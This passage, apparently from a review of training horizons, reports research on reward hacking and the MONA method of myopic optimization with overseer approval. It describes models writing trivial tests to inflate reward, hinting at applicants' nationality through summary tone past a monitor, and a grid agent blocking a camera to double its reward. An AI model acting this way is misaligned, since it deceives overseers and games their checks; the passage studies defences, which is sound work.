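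The longer horizon of the outer loop is only part of the explanation. When Krueger's group used a policy-gradient method as the outer loop, agents cooperated only if the method summed rewards over more than one step. With population-based training, they sometimes cooperated even when it replaced agents after every step. The likely reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is receiving the benefit when agents are compared. A simple Q-learning agent with no outer loop showed the same effect in three of five runs.

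In a simulated news recommender from the same paper, adding population-based training made predictions of users' clicks more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier actions, largely restored the intended behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the recommender.

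The horizon in the formula for a learned optimizer's objective may not be the effective one. Bae and colleagues used full training runs to choose the penalty in their one-step objective, and that choice acted as an outer loop with a long horizon. A designer who copied the formula but tuned the penalty on short runs might well get the short-horizon bias that Bae and colleagues avoided.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

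Lengthening the horizon helps only if the long-run score measures what the designer wants. The final loss of a training run usually comes close to measuring this. In reinforcement learning, an agent may be able to raise its later rewards by interfering with how people evaluate it, and a longer horizon then gives it more opportunity to do so.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore shortens the horizon on purpose. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its own immediate reward. To keep the agent useful on longer tasks, this reward includes an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It has no incentive to take a step whose only benefit is to set up a trick that earns reward later.

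They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both the same rewards. Two of the three tests used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
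- The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor didn't catch. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without that information.
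- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two blocks for a double reward. With a horizon of one step, it did not.

In the grid world, longer horizons made the agent more likely to use the camera trick. But when the overseer's judgements were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

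Like the value estimates and bootstrapped targets described earlier, the overseer's approval adds information about the future to a short-run score. The designer of an optimizer wants that information to reflect real outcomes as closely as possible, but in MONA it must not depend on them. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hints about nationality returned.

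An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward, and it is unlikely to find good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar's group gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The group advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough, and proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.
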